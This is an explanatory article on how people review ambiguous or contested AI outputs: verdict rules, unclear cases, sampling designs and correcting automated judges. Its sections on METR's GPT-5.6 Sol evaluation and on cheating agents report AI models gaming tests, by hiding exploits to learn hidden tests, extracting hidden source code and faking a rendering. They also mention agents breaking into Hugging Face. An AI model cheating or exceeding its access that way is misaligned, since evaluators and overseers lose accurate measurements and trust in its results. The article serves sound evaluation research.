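# Human review of ambiguous or contested AI outputs, and who should decide what is reviewed

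## What human review of an AI output involves

Human review of AI outputs means people judging what an AI system has produced. The output may be an answer to a question, a piece of computer code, a mathematical proof, a decision to take down a social media post, or the record of what a system did during a task. Programs now do much of this judging. Some run code against a set of tests or compare an answer with a key, and others are language models that grade the output. An *automated judge* is any program, usually a language model, that scores or flags outputs before or instead of a person. People review an output when the program cannot settle the matter or when somebody disputes its result. They can rarely look at everything, so most reviews cover only part of the material, and somebody has to choose which part.

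### Ambiguous and contested outputs

An output is *ambiguous* when the available evidence or the written rules do not settle which verdict is correct. It is *contested* when at least one party disputes its verdict. Many outputs are both, but an output can be one without the other.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes an output that was ambiguous even though its reviewers agreed on the grade. The paper looks for flaws in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers test AI models. In one task, the model Claude Opus 4.6 had to break into a piece of software, which required a secret key. The model apparently recalled the key from its training data instead of looking for it, entered it and passed. That might be a violation, or it might be fair use of public knowledge. On a scale from 0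 (no evidence of a violation) to 3 (a violation that affects the result), the human grader and two automated judges all gave the case a 1, which means the evidence was inconclusive.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a verdict that was disputed but not ambiguous. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a reported problem from an open-source project and runs hidden tests on the model's fix. For one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A model that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails. OpenAI's engineers objected to this result, and anyone who reads the task and runs such a fix can see that it works.

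The two cases need different remedies. A competent person can settle the disputed fix by looking at it once, but another look at the remembered key achieves nothing until somebody decides what the rule is. *Judgment Sieve* (2023), a study of how groups judge things, similarly separates items that come with too little context from items that people see differently, and its method offers extra context for the first and a discussion for the second. If reviewers still disagree, another reviewer or a panel may settle the matter. This is called *adjudication*.

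Reviewers may disagree because an output is ambiguous or because one of them made a mistake. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, point out that two people counting how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document may differ because one of them lost concentration, whereas two people looking for sexist language may differ because they have had different experiences. Reviewers can also agree on an output that is ambiguous. If a form allows only "yes" or "no", a reviewer who finds both answers reasonable has to pick one, and the form does not record the doubt. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, therefore also let reviewers mark every answer they consider reasonable.

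### Where people review outputs

People review AI outputs in four main settings, and a mistake costs something different in each.

In training, verdicts become the labels a model learns from, so a wrong verdict can teach it the wrong behaviour. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of automatic checkers and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong passes that a model can learn to trigger may stall its progress or wreck it. Human labels can also depend on which annotators are included. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Bad labels can also be hard to notice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that swapping 10% of the labels recording which of two answers people preferred lowered the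 trained model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

A wrong verdict in scoring a test misstates what a model can do, which can affect decisions about releasing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* confirms that such scores inform the company's deployment and safety decisions. The effect on results can be large. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat.

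Incident investigators reconstruct what a system did and why, and a wrong conclusion can leave the real cause in place. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) did this work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In decisions about people, a wrong verdict affects someone who may never have agreed to any test, such as an applicant who loses an interview or a writer whose post is removed. The criteria are also often vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) observes that people legitimately differ over what counts as "harmful" speech or a "strong" job application, and that a model applying such criteria has to choose one interpretation.

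### From population to published claim

Every review starts with a *population*, which is all the outputs its conclusion should cover. A *selection rule* determines which of them go to human reviewers, and the *reviewed set* is the outputs those reviewers actually examine. The reviewers give each output in the set a *verdict*, and somebody writes a *published claim* based on the verdicts. The *review scope* applies to the whole process and consists of the questions, dates, systems, records and people that the review may examine.

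An invented example shows how errors get into a review. A shop uses an AI assistant to answer questions about refunds. In May the assistant gave 1,000 answers, and the shop wants to know how many were wrong. Suppose 100 of them (10%) were wrong, though nobody knows this yet. The staff have time to check 50 of the answers.

The reviewers' records may be incomplete. Perhaps the assistant gave 1,250 answers, but the shop's software failed to save 250 from the busiest days. *Coverage*, the share of the relevant outputs or activity that the reviewers' records contain, is then 80%. If 75 of the lost answers were wrong, the true error rate is 175 in 1,250, or 14%, but reviewers cannot discover this from the saved answers, however carefully they check them.

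Even if the 1,000 answers are complete, the estimated error rate depends on which ones the staff check. If they draw 50 at random, they should find about five wrong answers, though in roughly 19 draws out of 20 the number will be anywhere from two to nine, which gives estimates from 4% to 18%. If an automated judge instead flags 150 answers as suspect, and 75 of those are wrong, the staff might check 50 of the flagged answers, find about 25 wrong, and estimate an error rate of 50%. The 25 wrong answers that the judge missed have no chance of being checked by a person. This is *verification bias*, an error in an estimate that arises when the first verdict influences which cases people check.

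The staff may also review fewer answers than planned. Suppose the random sample of 50 answers contains five wrong ones, three of them in the ten longest conversations. If the staff leave those ten conversations until last and run out of time before reaching them, they will find two errors in 40 answers, a rate of 5% rather than the 10% in the full sample.

Suppose the staff do finish. One reviewer misremembers the refund period and marks two correct answers as wrong. Another passes a wrong answer because the automated judge marked it correct. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. The staff count six errors, or 12%, which looks close to the truth only because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. If the shop's policy doesn't mention gift cards, the result will also differ by two percentage points depending on whether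 the staff count an answer about a gift card as an error.

A review can be free of mistakes and still lead to a bad claim. If reviewers find five errors in 50 randomly chosen answers from May, it is fair to report exactly that. The claim "Our assistant is 90% accurate" omits the margin of error and applies one month's result to all future months.

OpenAI's audit of another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, followed the same steps. OpenAI wanted to find which of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, so that a pass or a fail meant little. An automated filter flagged 286. Five software engineers then reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark. In a parallel review, AI agents investigated the same 286 tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4%. OpenAI published an estimate of about 30%. Both reviews'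 percentages count the other 445 tasks as sound, although the engineers never examined them, so 249 is a minimum if the engineers judged correctly.

### Automated judges, transcripts and the people who check them

A reviewer needs the *transcript*, the record of what the model wrote, reasoned and did in one run, because a score does not show how the model got it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses the term "surface pass" for a run that gets full credit, regardless of the process behind it. It sorts these passes into legitimate ones, unearned ones, and unearned ones that involved cheating, all of which have the same final score.

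Transcripts can also be too long for people to review without automated help. Mohl and colleagues note that a single benchmark task can consume between 100 million and 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). So an automated judge reads the transcripts first, and people check the judge. Guerdan and colleagues describe the usual method, in which several people rate a set of outputs, and researchers merge the ratings into one "gold label" for each output and count how often the judge agrees. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) used a simpler check. One annotator labelled 50 answers per model for each type of question, and the automated judge agreed at least 98% of the time.

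When faults are rare, an automated judge can agree with people on most items and still miss most of the faults. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) compares automated judges with people at finding faulty items in tests of grammar. On one test, some automated judges agreed with the human majority about 94 to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did, but they caught only 9 to 20% of the faulty items, while one person caught 47%. None of the automated judges was worth more than a single human judge. Agreement among several automated judges is no substitute for human judgment either. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models rating the quality of answers reached 88% of the level at which people agreed with one another, but only 58% and 66% on two more subjective scales.

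Human checks can also correct a judge's totals. The shop's automated judge flagged 150 answers in 1,000, so its raw error rate is 15% when the truth is 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a correction based on a calibration set, a group of outputs whose right verdicts are known. In its simplest form the arithmetic goes like this. The judge flags 75% of the wrong answers (75 of 100) and 8.3% of the correct ones (75 of 900). Subtract the false-alarm rate from the raw rate, then divide by the gap between the two flagging rates:

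(0.15 − 0.083) ÷ (0.75 − 0.083) = 0.10

The shop can learn those two flagging rates only if people check some answers that the judge passed as well as some that it flagged. The method also needs a reasonably good judge, because if a judge flags correct answers almost as often as wrong ones, the divisor approaches zero and the estimate becomes unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this instability.

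Human reviewers also know things that a scoring program does not take into account. Mohl and colleagues found that automated judges sometimes reported missing software as a benchmark fault when the designers had left it out on purpose. Code tests check even less. When METR (2026) asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, the maintainers found many not good enough to accept. Epoch AI, a research institute, held back scores on its mathematics benchmark for a similar reason. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the institute wanted a thorough human review before it published corrected results. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the update that followed, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

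Human verdicts can still be wrong. Mohl and colleagues caution that their graders may have missed violations in long transcripts full of code, and that the seriousness of a violation is partly a matter of judgment.

### Trust, and control over the scope

Anyone who runs or relies on a review needs to know when people can trust a partial or hurried one, and who should choose what reviewers examine.

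The shop in the example answered only to itself, but review is more delicate when the party under review holds the records. A *developer*, the company that builds the AI system, may decide which dates an outside reviewer examines, which transcripts the reviewer receives and how long the review can last. An *embedded evaluator*, an outside reviewer who works inside the developer with access to its internal systems and staff, gets a closer view. But this access still depends on terms the developer must accept. After the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied dates that Greenblatt (2026) describes as "the period OpenAI defined as in-scope", and OpenAI could require *redaction*, the removal of material from a report before publication.

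Good sampling cannot make up for a badly chosen scope. If a developer hands over only some of its records, a random sample of fifty transcripts from them can support a conclusion about those records but not about the rest.

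## Deciding in advance what counts as a failure, and what to do with unclear cases

The shop's error rate depended on how the staff counted an answer about a gift card. If they decide how to count it after seeing the total, they are partly choosing the result. They can avoid this by writing down the review question and the *verdict rules* (the instructions for reaching a verdict) before anyone reads the May answers.

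### Writing the question and the rules

"Is our assistant reliable?" is too vague to review. A better question is "In what share of its May answers did the assistant promise a refund that our policy doesn't allow, or refuse one that it does?" It specifies which answers to review and which kind of failure to count.

Reviewers also have to agree on the unit they are counting. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reports interviews with ten researchers who had worked on data annotation. One researcher's team had looked for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts and had to decide whether an exchange that repeated a claim three times counted once or three times. They chose longer passages as the unit because annotators then agreed more often, but their counts missed the repetition, which the researcher thought would affect anyone listening. Reviewers likewise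 have to decide whether an AI agent that tries to cheat five times in one run counts as one failure or five.

A definition of failure can describe forbidden conduct or set a general standard. METR's definition of cheating, given below, describes conduct. OpenAI used a general standard when it looked for misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks taken from its own employees. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI counted actions that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", and found them in about one task in 400. Reviewers can apply a description of conduct more consistently, but a general standard also covers failures that the description's writers didn't think of. However, reviewers may disagree about what a reasonable user would anticipate or object to. A review can use a description for the common failures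 and a general standard for everything else.

Borderline examples show reviewers where the line falls between correct and wrong answers. The shop could test its draft rules on 50 answers from April, which are outside the May population, and write up the ones that staff disagreed about. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes how researchers used a pilot of about this size to find missing rules before formal labelling began. The shop's finished rules might say that an answer with the right decision but the wrong number of days is wrong, and that a rude but accurate answer is correct.

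The form needs an "unclear" verdict as well as a pass and a fail. Kraus and Kroll offered "Maybe" alongside "Yes" and "No" when they asked people whether certain questions called for an opinion or a value judgment. Hurried reviewers may overuse this option, so the form should ask why the case is unclear and what would settle it. The rules should state how to count unclear verdicts in the total.

The rules should name the person who may change them. Any reviewer should be able to propose a change, but nobody who stands to gain from it should approve it alone. Preferably, the person who approves it should not know which way it would move the result.

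### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on how evaluators treat doubtful runs. METR wanted to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. This is the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time.

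METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and uses the average time of their successful attempts as each task's length. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

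Before calculating the horizon, METR looks for runs in which the model may have cheated. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspect runs, and several people then check these and settle their scores. METR defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about one task's hidden tests, and on another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and the horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR treated those runs.

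| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. The intervals don't cover this difference, because each one shows only the uncertainty left after METR has chosen a treatment. The interval for the standard method ends at 40 hours, well short of both other estimates.

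Discarding the doubtful runs produced the widest interval here, though it may look like the neutral choice. If a model cheats in all six runs of a task, discarding them removes the task altogether, and this left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are meant to take 16 hours or more. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks that a model can solve and tasks that it can't, so that it can bracket the model's ability between them. With too few long tasks left, the data put little limit on how high the estimate could go, and the upper end reached 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

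The other two treatments also have weaknesses. Counting an attempt to cheat as a failure gives the model no credit for a task it might have solved honestly, while counting it as a success gives credit for a task it may have been unable to solve. The right choice depends on what the review is meant to find out. If METR wants to know whether people can rely on the model to do a task as instructed, cheating is a failure. If it wants to know how capable the model is, a run in which the model cheated is closer to missing data, because nobody has seen what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated.

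METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's post before publication. This evidence is weaker than a robust measurement would have been, because the trend might have changed and METR did not produce the scores itself.

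METR's estimates were also uncertain for reasons other than cheating. METR (2026) had already noted in January that they could typically be off by a factor of about two in either direction, and by more for the strongest models. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's update in November 2026 added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These should help to bound the estimates for strong models, but METR will still have to decide how to count a run in which the model cheats. It also warns that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, so unclear instructions may produce some of the doubtful runs.

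### A simpler case with 200 runs

Suppose reviewers examine 200 runs from each of two coding agents. They record 110 passes, 60 failures and 30 unclear cases for Agent A, and 120 passes, 70 failures and 10 unclear cases for Agent B.

| Treatment of unclear cases | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 110 ÷ 200 = 55% | 120 ÷ 200 = 60% |
| Drop | 110 ÷ 170 = 64.7% | 120 ÷ 190 = 63.2% |
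| Count as passes | 140 ÷ 200 = 70% | 130 ÷ 200 = 65% |

Agent B is better if unclear cases count as failures, and Agent A is better otherwise. Anyone who decides how to count unclear cases after seeing the table can therefore choose which agent comes out ahead.

The figure of 64.7% assumes that Agent A's 30 unclear runs would split in the same way as the 170 clear ones, with about 19 passes and 11 failures. That may be false, because long or complicated runs are often harder to judge and may also fail more often. Reviewers should therefore report that Agent A passed between 55% and 70% of its runs, and that 30 of the 200 were unclear. If they also want a single figure, they should count the unclear runs by the rule they chose in advance.

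The range is 15 percentage points wide because 15% of the runs are unclear. Testing the agent on more runs reduces the ordinary sampling error, but if 15% of 2,000 runs are unclear, the range is still 15 points wide. To narrow it, reviewers have to settle unclear cases. If they settle 20 of the 30 and find 12 passes and 8 failures, Agent A has 122 passes, 68 failures and 10 unclear cases, and the range shrinks to between 61% and 66%.

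Whether reviewing the unclear cases is worth the time depends on the decision that follows. If a company will use Agent A as long as it passes at least half its runs, it can stop, because even the lowest figure is 55%. If the company requires 75%, it can also stop, because the agent can't reach that figure. If it requires 60%, the agent needs 120 passes, so the result depends on the unclear cases. Reviewers can then review them until they find ten passes, which meets the requirement, or 21 failures, which makes it impossible to meet.

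### Why cases are unclear, and what to do about each cause

More review settles a case only if it addresses the reason the case is unclear. The evidence may be missing, the rules may be vague, or reasonable people may hold different standards. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), which studies judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, similarly attributes disagreement to ambiguous text, unclear guidelines and differences between annotators. Harvey and colleagues also list ordinary mistakes and using the wrong kind of annotator, such as an AI system when the task is to record human preferences.

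Annotation managers often assume that annotators who disagree have made mistakes. Harvey and colleagues cite an earlier study in which managers responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting many annotators' work and refusing to pay them. This does not fix vague instructions or missing data.

Asking reviewers why they disagree helps. The annotators in *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, reviewed their own disagreements. At first they gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and recognised that some differing answers were both correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. They attributed most of the remaining disagreements to different interpretations, and usually accepted that the other person's reading was valid. Some annotators may have been reluctant to call a colleague wrong, but the exercise still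 removed many disagreements that a panel would otherwise have had to consider.

When a case is unclear because evidence is missing, reviewers need more evidence. To tell whether an agent found a password or guessed it, a reviewer needs the log of the files the agent opened. A second reviewer with the same incomplete transcript won't help. Preparing material for review can also remove evidence. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had people rate the clarity of websites' terms of service, and had to decide whether to remove the page formatting. Removing it made the text easier to read but risked losing the bold type and font sizes that affect clarity. If nobody can recover the evidence, the case should stay unclear. Harvey and colleagues list filtering out unclear items as a possible solution. That may be reasonable for training data, but METR's results show that it can distort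 a measurement.

When a rule is vague, as in the case of Claude Opus 4.6 and the remembered key, whoever is in charge of the rule needs to decide how it applies. Reviewers can then apply that decision to every similar case.

A pilot can catch many gaps of this kind, but it is hard to tell whether it has caught them all. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, five people labeled each item after a pilot, and all five chose different labels only about 1% of the time. The paper cites this as evidence that the guidelines were clear and that the remaining disagreement came from borderline cases. This is weak evidence on its own, because five people guessing at random among five labels would all differ less than 4% of the time.

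Different standards are harder to deal with. Harvey and colleagues again suggest better instructions, but Kraus and Kroll warn that overly rigid definitions can make people agree on something useless. They describe a study of television violence in which coders following detailed rules agreed with one another, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

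The right advice depends on whose standard the review is meant to measure. A shop can decide what its own staff must count as rude, and instructions will then settle most cases. If it wants to know what customers find rude, it has to ask them, because a definition from head office would hide their differences. Kraus and Kroll took this approach when a company had to choose between two filters for a chatbot. They asked 80 people who resembled the chatbot's users to rate 50 questions that one filter blocked and the other allowed, with about 16 people rating each question. The raters often disagreed with one another, but their ratings leaned towards the stricter filter, and Kraus and Kroll chose it.

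When reviewers disagree, a review should publish the split. "Nine of 16 reviewers objected" is more informative than "objectionable". *Counting on Consensus* (2026) recommends reporting the distribution of labels as well as a measure of agreement, and cautions that low agreement doesn't necessarily mean poor data.

### When a new kind of failure appears

Rules fixed in advance can miss misbehaviour nobody expected, and AI systems do find new ways to misbehave. In June 2025 METR reported that it had seen increasingly clear attempts to cheat on its tasks over the previous few months. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, noticed agents taking shortcuts while testing whether they could do freelance work. Some agents, for example, used an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. The researchers then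 built a separate benchmark for cheating. A reviewer whose rules covered only the quality of the finished picture might have passed the fake.

The objection is a good reason to let people change the rules, but not to start without any. Reviewers should have a place to record anything troubling that the rules don't cover. If the person in charge then adds a rule, reviewers should apply it to every output, including those already judged. Suppose the rule is added after reviewers have judged 100 of 200 runs, and 16 of the 200, spread evenly, break it. If reviewers apply the rule only from then on, they will find eight violations instead of 16, and it will look as though the behaviour began halfway through.

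Harvey and colleagues followed this practice in their study. The first author started with a list of topics to look for in the interview transcripts, added more while reading, then reread all the transcripts with the full list. METR (2026) did something comparable when it enlarged its set of tasks in January. It re-estimated older models' time horizons and plotted the old and new figures together. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. If METR had used the new tasks only for new models, its graph would have compared old and new models on different sets of tasks.

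A log of rule changes lets outsiders check whether anybody adjusted the rules to get a better result. For each change, it should give the date, the old and new wording, the case that prompted it, the person who approved it and the number of verdicts that changed. Reviewers can rescore earlier cases only if they have kept the original transcripts and have time to reread them. If they don't have the time, they can calculate the failure rate under the original rules and describe the new misbehaviour separately, without claiming to know how common it is.

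## Choosing which outputs people will check

Which outputs people should check depends on whether the review is meant to find failures or measure how common they are. A company that wants to repair its assistant's bad answers should have reviewers check the kinds of answers that are likely to be bad, but measuring the failure rate requires a sample that represents all the answers, even though most of them will be fine.

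A hypothetical company has 10,000 outputs and enough reviewers to check 400. An automated judge has flagged 800 of the outputs as probably bad. The company doesn't yet know that 60% of the flagged outputs and 2% of the unflagged ones are bad, for a total of 664.

### Five selection rules

*Simple random sampling* gives every output the same chance of being checked. Reviewers should find about 27 bad outputs in the 400 checks, and in about 19 samples out of 20 the estimated failure rate will be within 2.4 percentage points of the true rate. Because the judge doesn't influence which outputs are chosen, reviewers may also find kinds of failure that it never flags. The drawback is that more than 370 of the 400 checks are of good outputs.

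*Stratified random sampling* divides the outputs into groups, or *strata*, and draws a random sample from each. The strata might be flagged and unflagged outputs, different kinds of task, or bands of the judge's score. The company can check a larger share of a stratum where it expects more failures and correct for this afterwards, so it can use the same sample to find failures and estimate how common they are.

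*Highest risk first* sends people the outputs that the judge rates worst. If reviewers check 400 flagged outputs, they should find about 240 bad ones, nine times as many as in a simple random sample. But they learn nothing about the 9,200 unflagged outputs, and any overall rate they calculate will suffer from verification bias. Similarly, under *AS 1105*, a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard, American financial auditors may test items because they look suspicious, but may not project the results to the whole population.

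*Lowest confidence first* sends people the outputs for which the judge's confidence was lowest. This finds borderline cases well but passes over the judge's high-confidence errors. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested sampling methods on datasets that people had already judged in full, so they could compare each estimate with the full human result. In one dataset, which covered 19 question-answering systems, an automated judge scored whether the cited evidence supported each answer. For one system, the judge gave its top group of answers scores of almost 1, but people found only 77% of them supported. When Liu and colleagues allocated checks by the judge's uncertainty, that group got 5 checks instead of 25, and the mean squared error (the average squared distance between the estimate and the full human result) rose by 72%.

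Under the *disagreement between judges* rule, people check outputs that get different verdicts from two or more automated judges. Many of these outputs are likely to be ambiguous, so the rule suits a pilot in which the team is still looking for gaps in its verdict rules. It misses failures that every judge passes, and judges with similar training may well pass the same failures. Like the previous two rules, it doesn't give a failure rate for the whole population of outputs.

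A team can still use risk, confidence or disagreement to choose outputs for a measurement, as long as high-priority outputs become more likely to be chosen but not certain to be. Every output must have some chance of being checked, and the team must know that chance. More elaborate versions of this method don't always work better than simpler ones. Liu and colleagues tested two published methods that choose individual outputs this way, with about 250 human labels for each of the 19 systems. One beat plain stratified sampling on seven systems and the other on four.

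### Scoring everything, then checking a sample

The usual way to combine an automated judge with human reviewers has two stages. The judge scores every output, then people check a sample drawn with known selection probabilities. The human verdicts produce the estimate, and the judge's scores make it more precise. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) contrasts this method with the common practice of collecting human ratings only to show that a judge agrees with people, then discarding them and relying on the judge alone.

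1. The judge scores all the outputs.
2. The team divides them into strata by score and decides how many to check in each, before it sees any human verdict.
3. The team draws that number at random from each stratum. An output's selection probability is the number of checks in its stratum divided by the number of outputs there.
4. People give their verdicts.
5. The team calculates the failure rate in each stratum and weights it by the stratum's share of all outputs.

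As a formula:

estimated failure rate = Σ (N_h ÷ N) × (b_h ÷ n_h)

N is the total number of outputs and N_h is the number in stratum h. People checked n_h outputs in that stratum and judged b_h of them bad. Σ means adding up the results for all the strata.

Suppose the company checks 200 flagged outputs and finds 120 bad, then checks 200 unflagged outputs and finds 4 bad. The estimate is

(800 ÷ 10,000) × (120 ÷ 200) + (9,200 ÷ 10,000) × (4 ÷ 200) = 4.8% + 1.84% = 6.64%

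In effect, the weighting counts each checked output as 4 outputs if it was flagged and 46 if it was not. The 120 bad flagged outputs therefore represent 480, and the 4 bad unflagged ones represent 184, for a total of 664. Without the weighting, the company would report 124 bad outputs in 400, or 31%, which is nearly five times the weighted estimate. If people checked all 800 flagged outputs and nothing else, they would find about 480 bad outputs and miss about 184, more than a quarter of the total.

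The margin of error comes from adding up the uncertainty in each stratum. With p_h for the failure rate among the checked outputs in stratum h, the variance of the estimate is approximately

Σ (N_h ÷ N)² × p_h(1 − p_h) ÷ n_h × (1 − n_h ÷ N_h)

The last factor shrinks as people check more of a stratum and reaches zero when they have checked all of it. Here the square root of the variance is about 0.93 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 1.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 4.8% to 8.5%. The unflagged outputs account for 93% of the variance, but people found only four bad ones among them, so the symmetrical interval is rough. A more exact calculation puts the failure rate among unflagged outputs between about 0.5% and 5%, or 50 to 460 outputs, so the overall rate could be somewhat higher than 8.5%.

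Those four verdicts are also worth checking again because a reviewer who wrongly marks one unflagged output as bad raises the estimate by 46 outputs, or 0.46 percentage points. The same mistake on a flagged output adds only 0.04 points.

If people had found no failures in the 200 unflagged outputs they checked, the judge could still have missed some in the rest. When the true failure rate is 1.5%, a random sample of 200 contains no failures about 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1.5%, or 138 of the 9,200 unflagged outputs. When a sample contains no failures, dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately this limit.

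None of these calculations covers outputs that never reached the judge. Auditors have a similar problem with missing records. PCAOB's *AS 2315* warns that confirming the debts a company has recorded can't reveal debts it left out.

### How to divide the checks between strata

The company could have divided its 400 checks in other ways. The table assumes that the true failure rates are 60% and 2%.

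| Split | Flagged checks | Unflagged checks | Bad outputs found | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 32 | about 368 | 27 | ±2.4 points |
| Stratified, in proportion to size | 32 | 368 | 27 | ±1.9 points |
| Stratified, most precise split | 93 | 307 | 62 | ±1.6 points |
| Stratified, equal split | 200 | 200 | 124 | ±1.8 points |
| Stratified, three to one | 300 | 100 | 182 | ±2.5 points |
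| Flagged outputs only | 400 | 0 | 240 | no estimate |

*Neyman allocation* divides checks among strata in the way that gives the most precise estimate. As *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) explains, it gives more checks to strata whose outcomes vary more. Each stratum's number of checks is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. If nearly all the outputs in a stratum are good, or nearly all are bad, a few checks are enough to estimate the proportion that are good.

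The equal split looks better for a company that wants both to find bad outputs and to measure how often they occur. It finds twice as many bad outputs as the most precise split and widens the margin of error by only 0.2 points. The three-to-one split finds 58 more than the equal split, but it measures the rate slightly worse than a simple random sample would.

A team doesn't know the failure rates in advance, so it can't calculate the most precise split. It can guess them from the judge's scores, but the guess may be bad. When Liu and colleagues did this for the 19 question-answering systems, the effect on mean squared error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. They recommend starting with strata based on the judge's score and checking outputs from each stratum in proportion to its size. On their preference datasets, in which people chose between two answers, leaving out the score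 strata raised the error by 7% to 62%. The gain from stratifying by score disappeared when they shuffled the scores, which suggests that it came from the information in the scores.

Dividing a small sample into too many strata can make it less useful. In one test with 100 human labels, splitting each of four task groups into ten score bands created 40 strata, and 30 of those got only two labels each. Using five bands instead of ten worked better.

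A team could also check a small first batch and use the results to decide where to look next. This makes the final estimate harder to trust, because the early verdicts affect their own weight in it. In one version that Liu and colleagues tested, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. Teams that want to report a standard interval should fix the numbers beforehand.

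The best split may be different again if the purpose is to choose between systems. With 100 labels per system, the uncertainty-based split led to the wrong choice in 14.2% of trials, compared with 10.1% for the proportional split. At 250 labels per system, the uncertainty-based split still led to the best system being chosen less often, even though it gave more accurate estimates for most individual systems.

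### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* is a close relative of the two-stage method. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and a small number of trusted measurements. In a review, the judge's scores are the predictions and the human verdicts are the measurements. For a failure rate, the formula is

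estimate = judge's rate on all outputs − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict) on the checked outputs

Each verdict counts as 1 for bad and 0 for good. The second term, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the *rectifier*, measures how much the judge overcounts or undercounts bad outputs.

Suppose the company draws a simple random sample of 400 outputs that happens to contain 40 flagged outputs, of which 24 are bad, and 360 unflagged outputs, of which 7 are bad. People therefore find 31 bad outputs, or 7.75%. This is too high because 10% of the sample is flagged, compared with 8% of all outputs. The judge flagged 9 more outputs in the sample than people found bad, which is 2.25% of 400. Subtracting this from the share of all outputs that the judge flagged gives an estimate of 8% − 2.25% = 5.75%.

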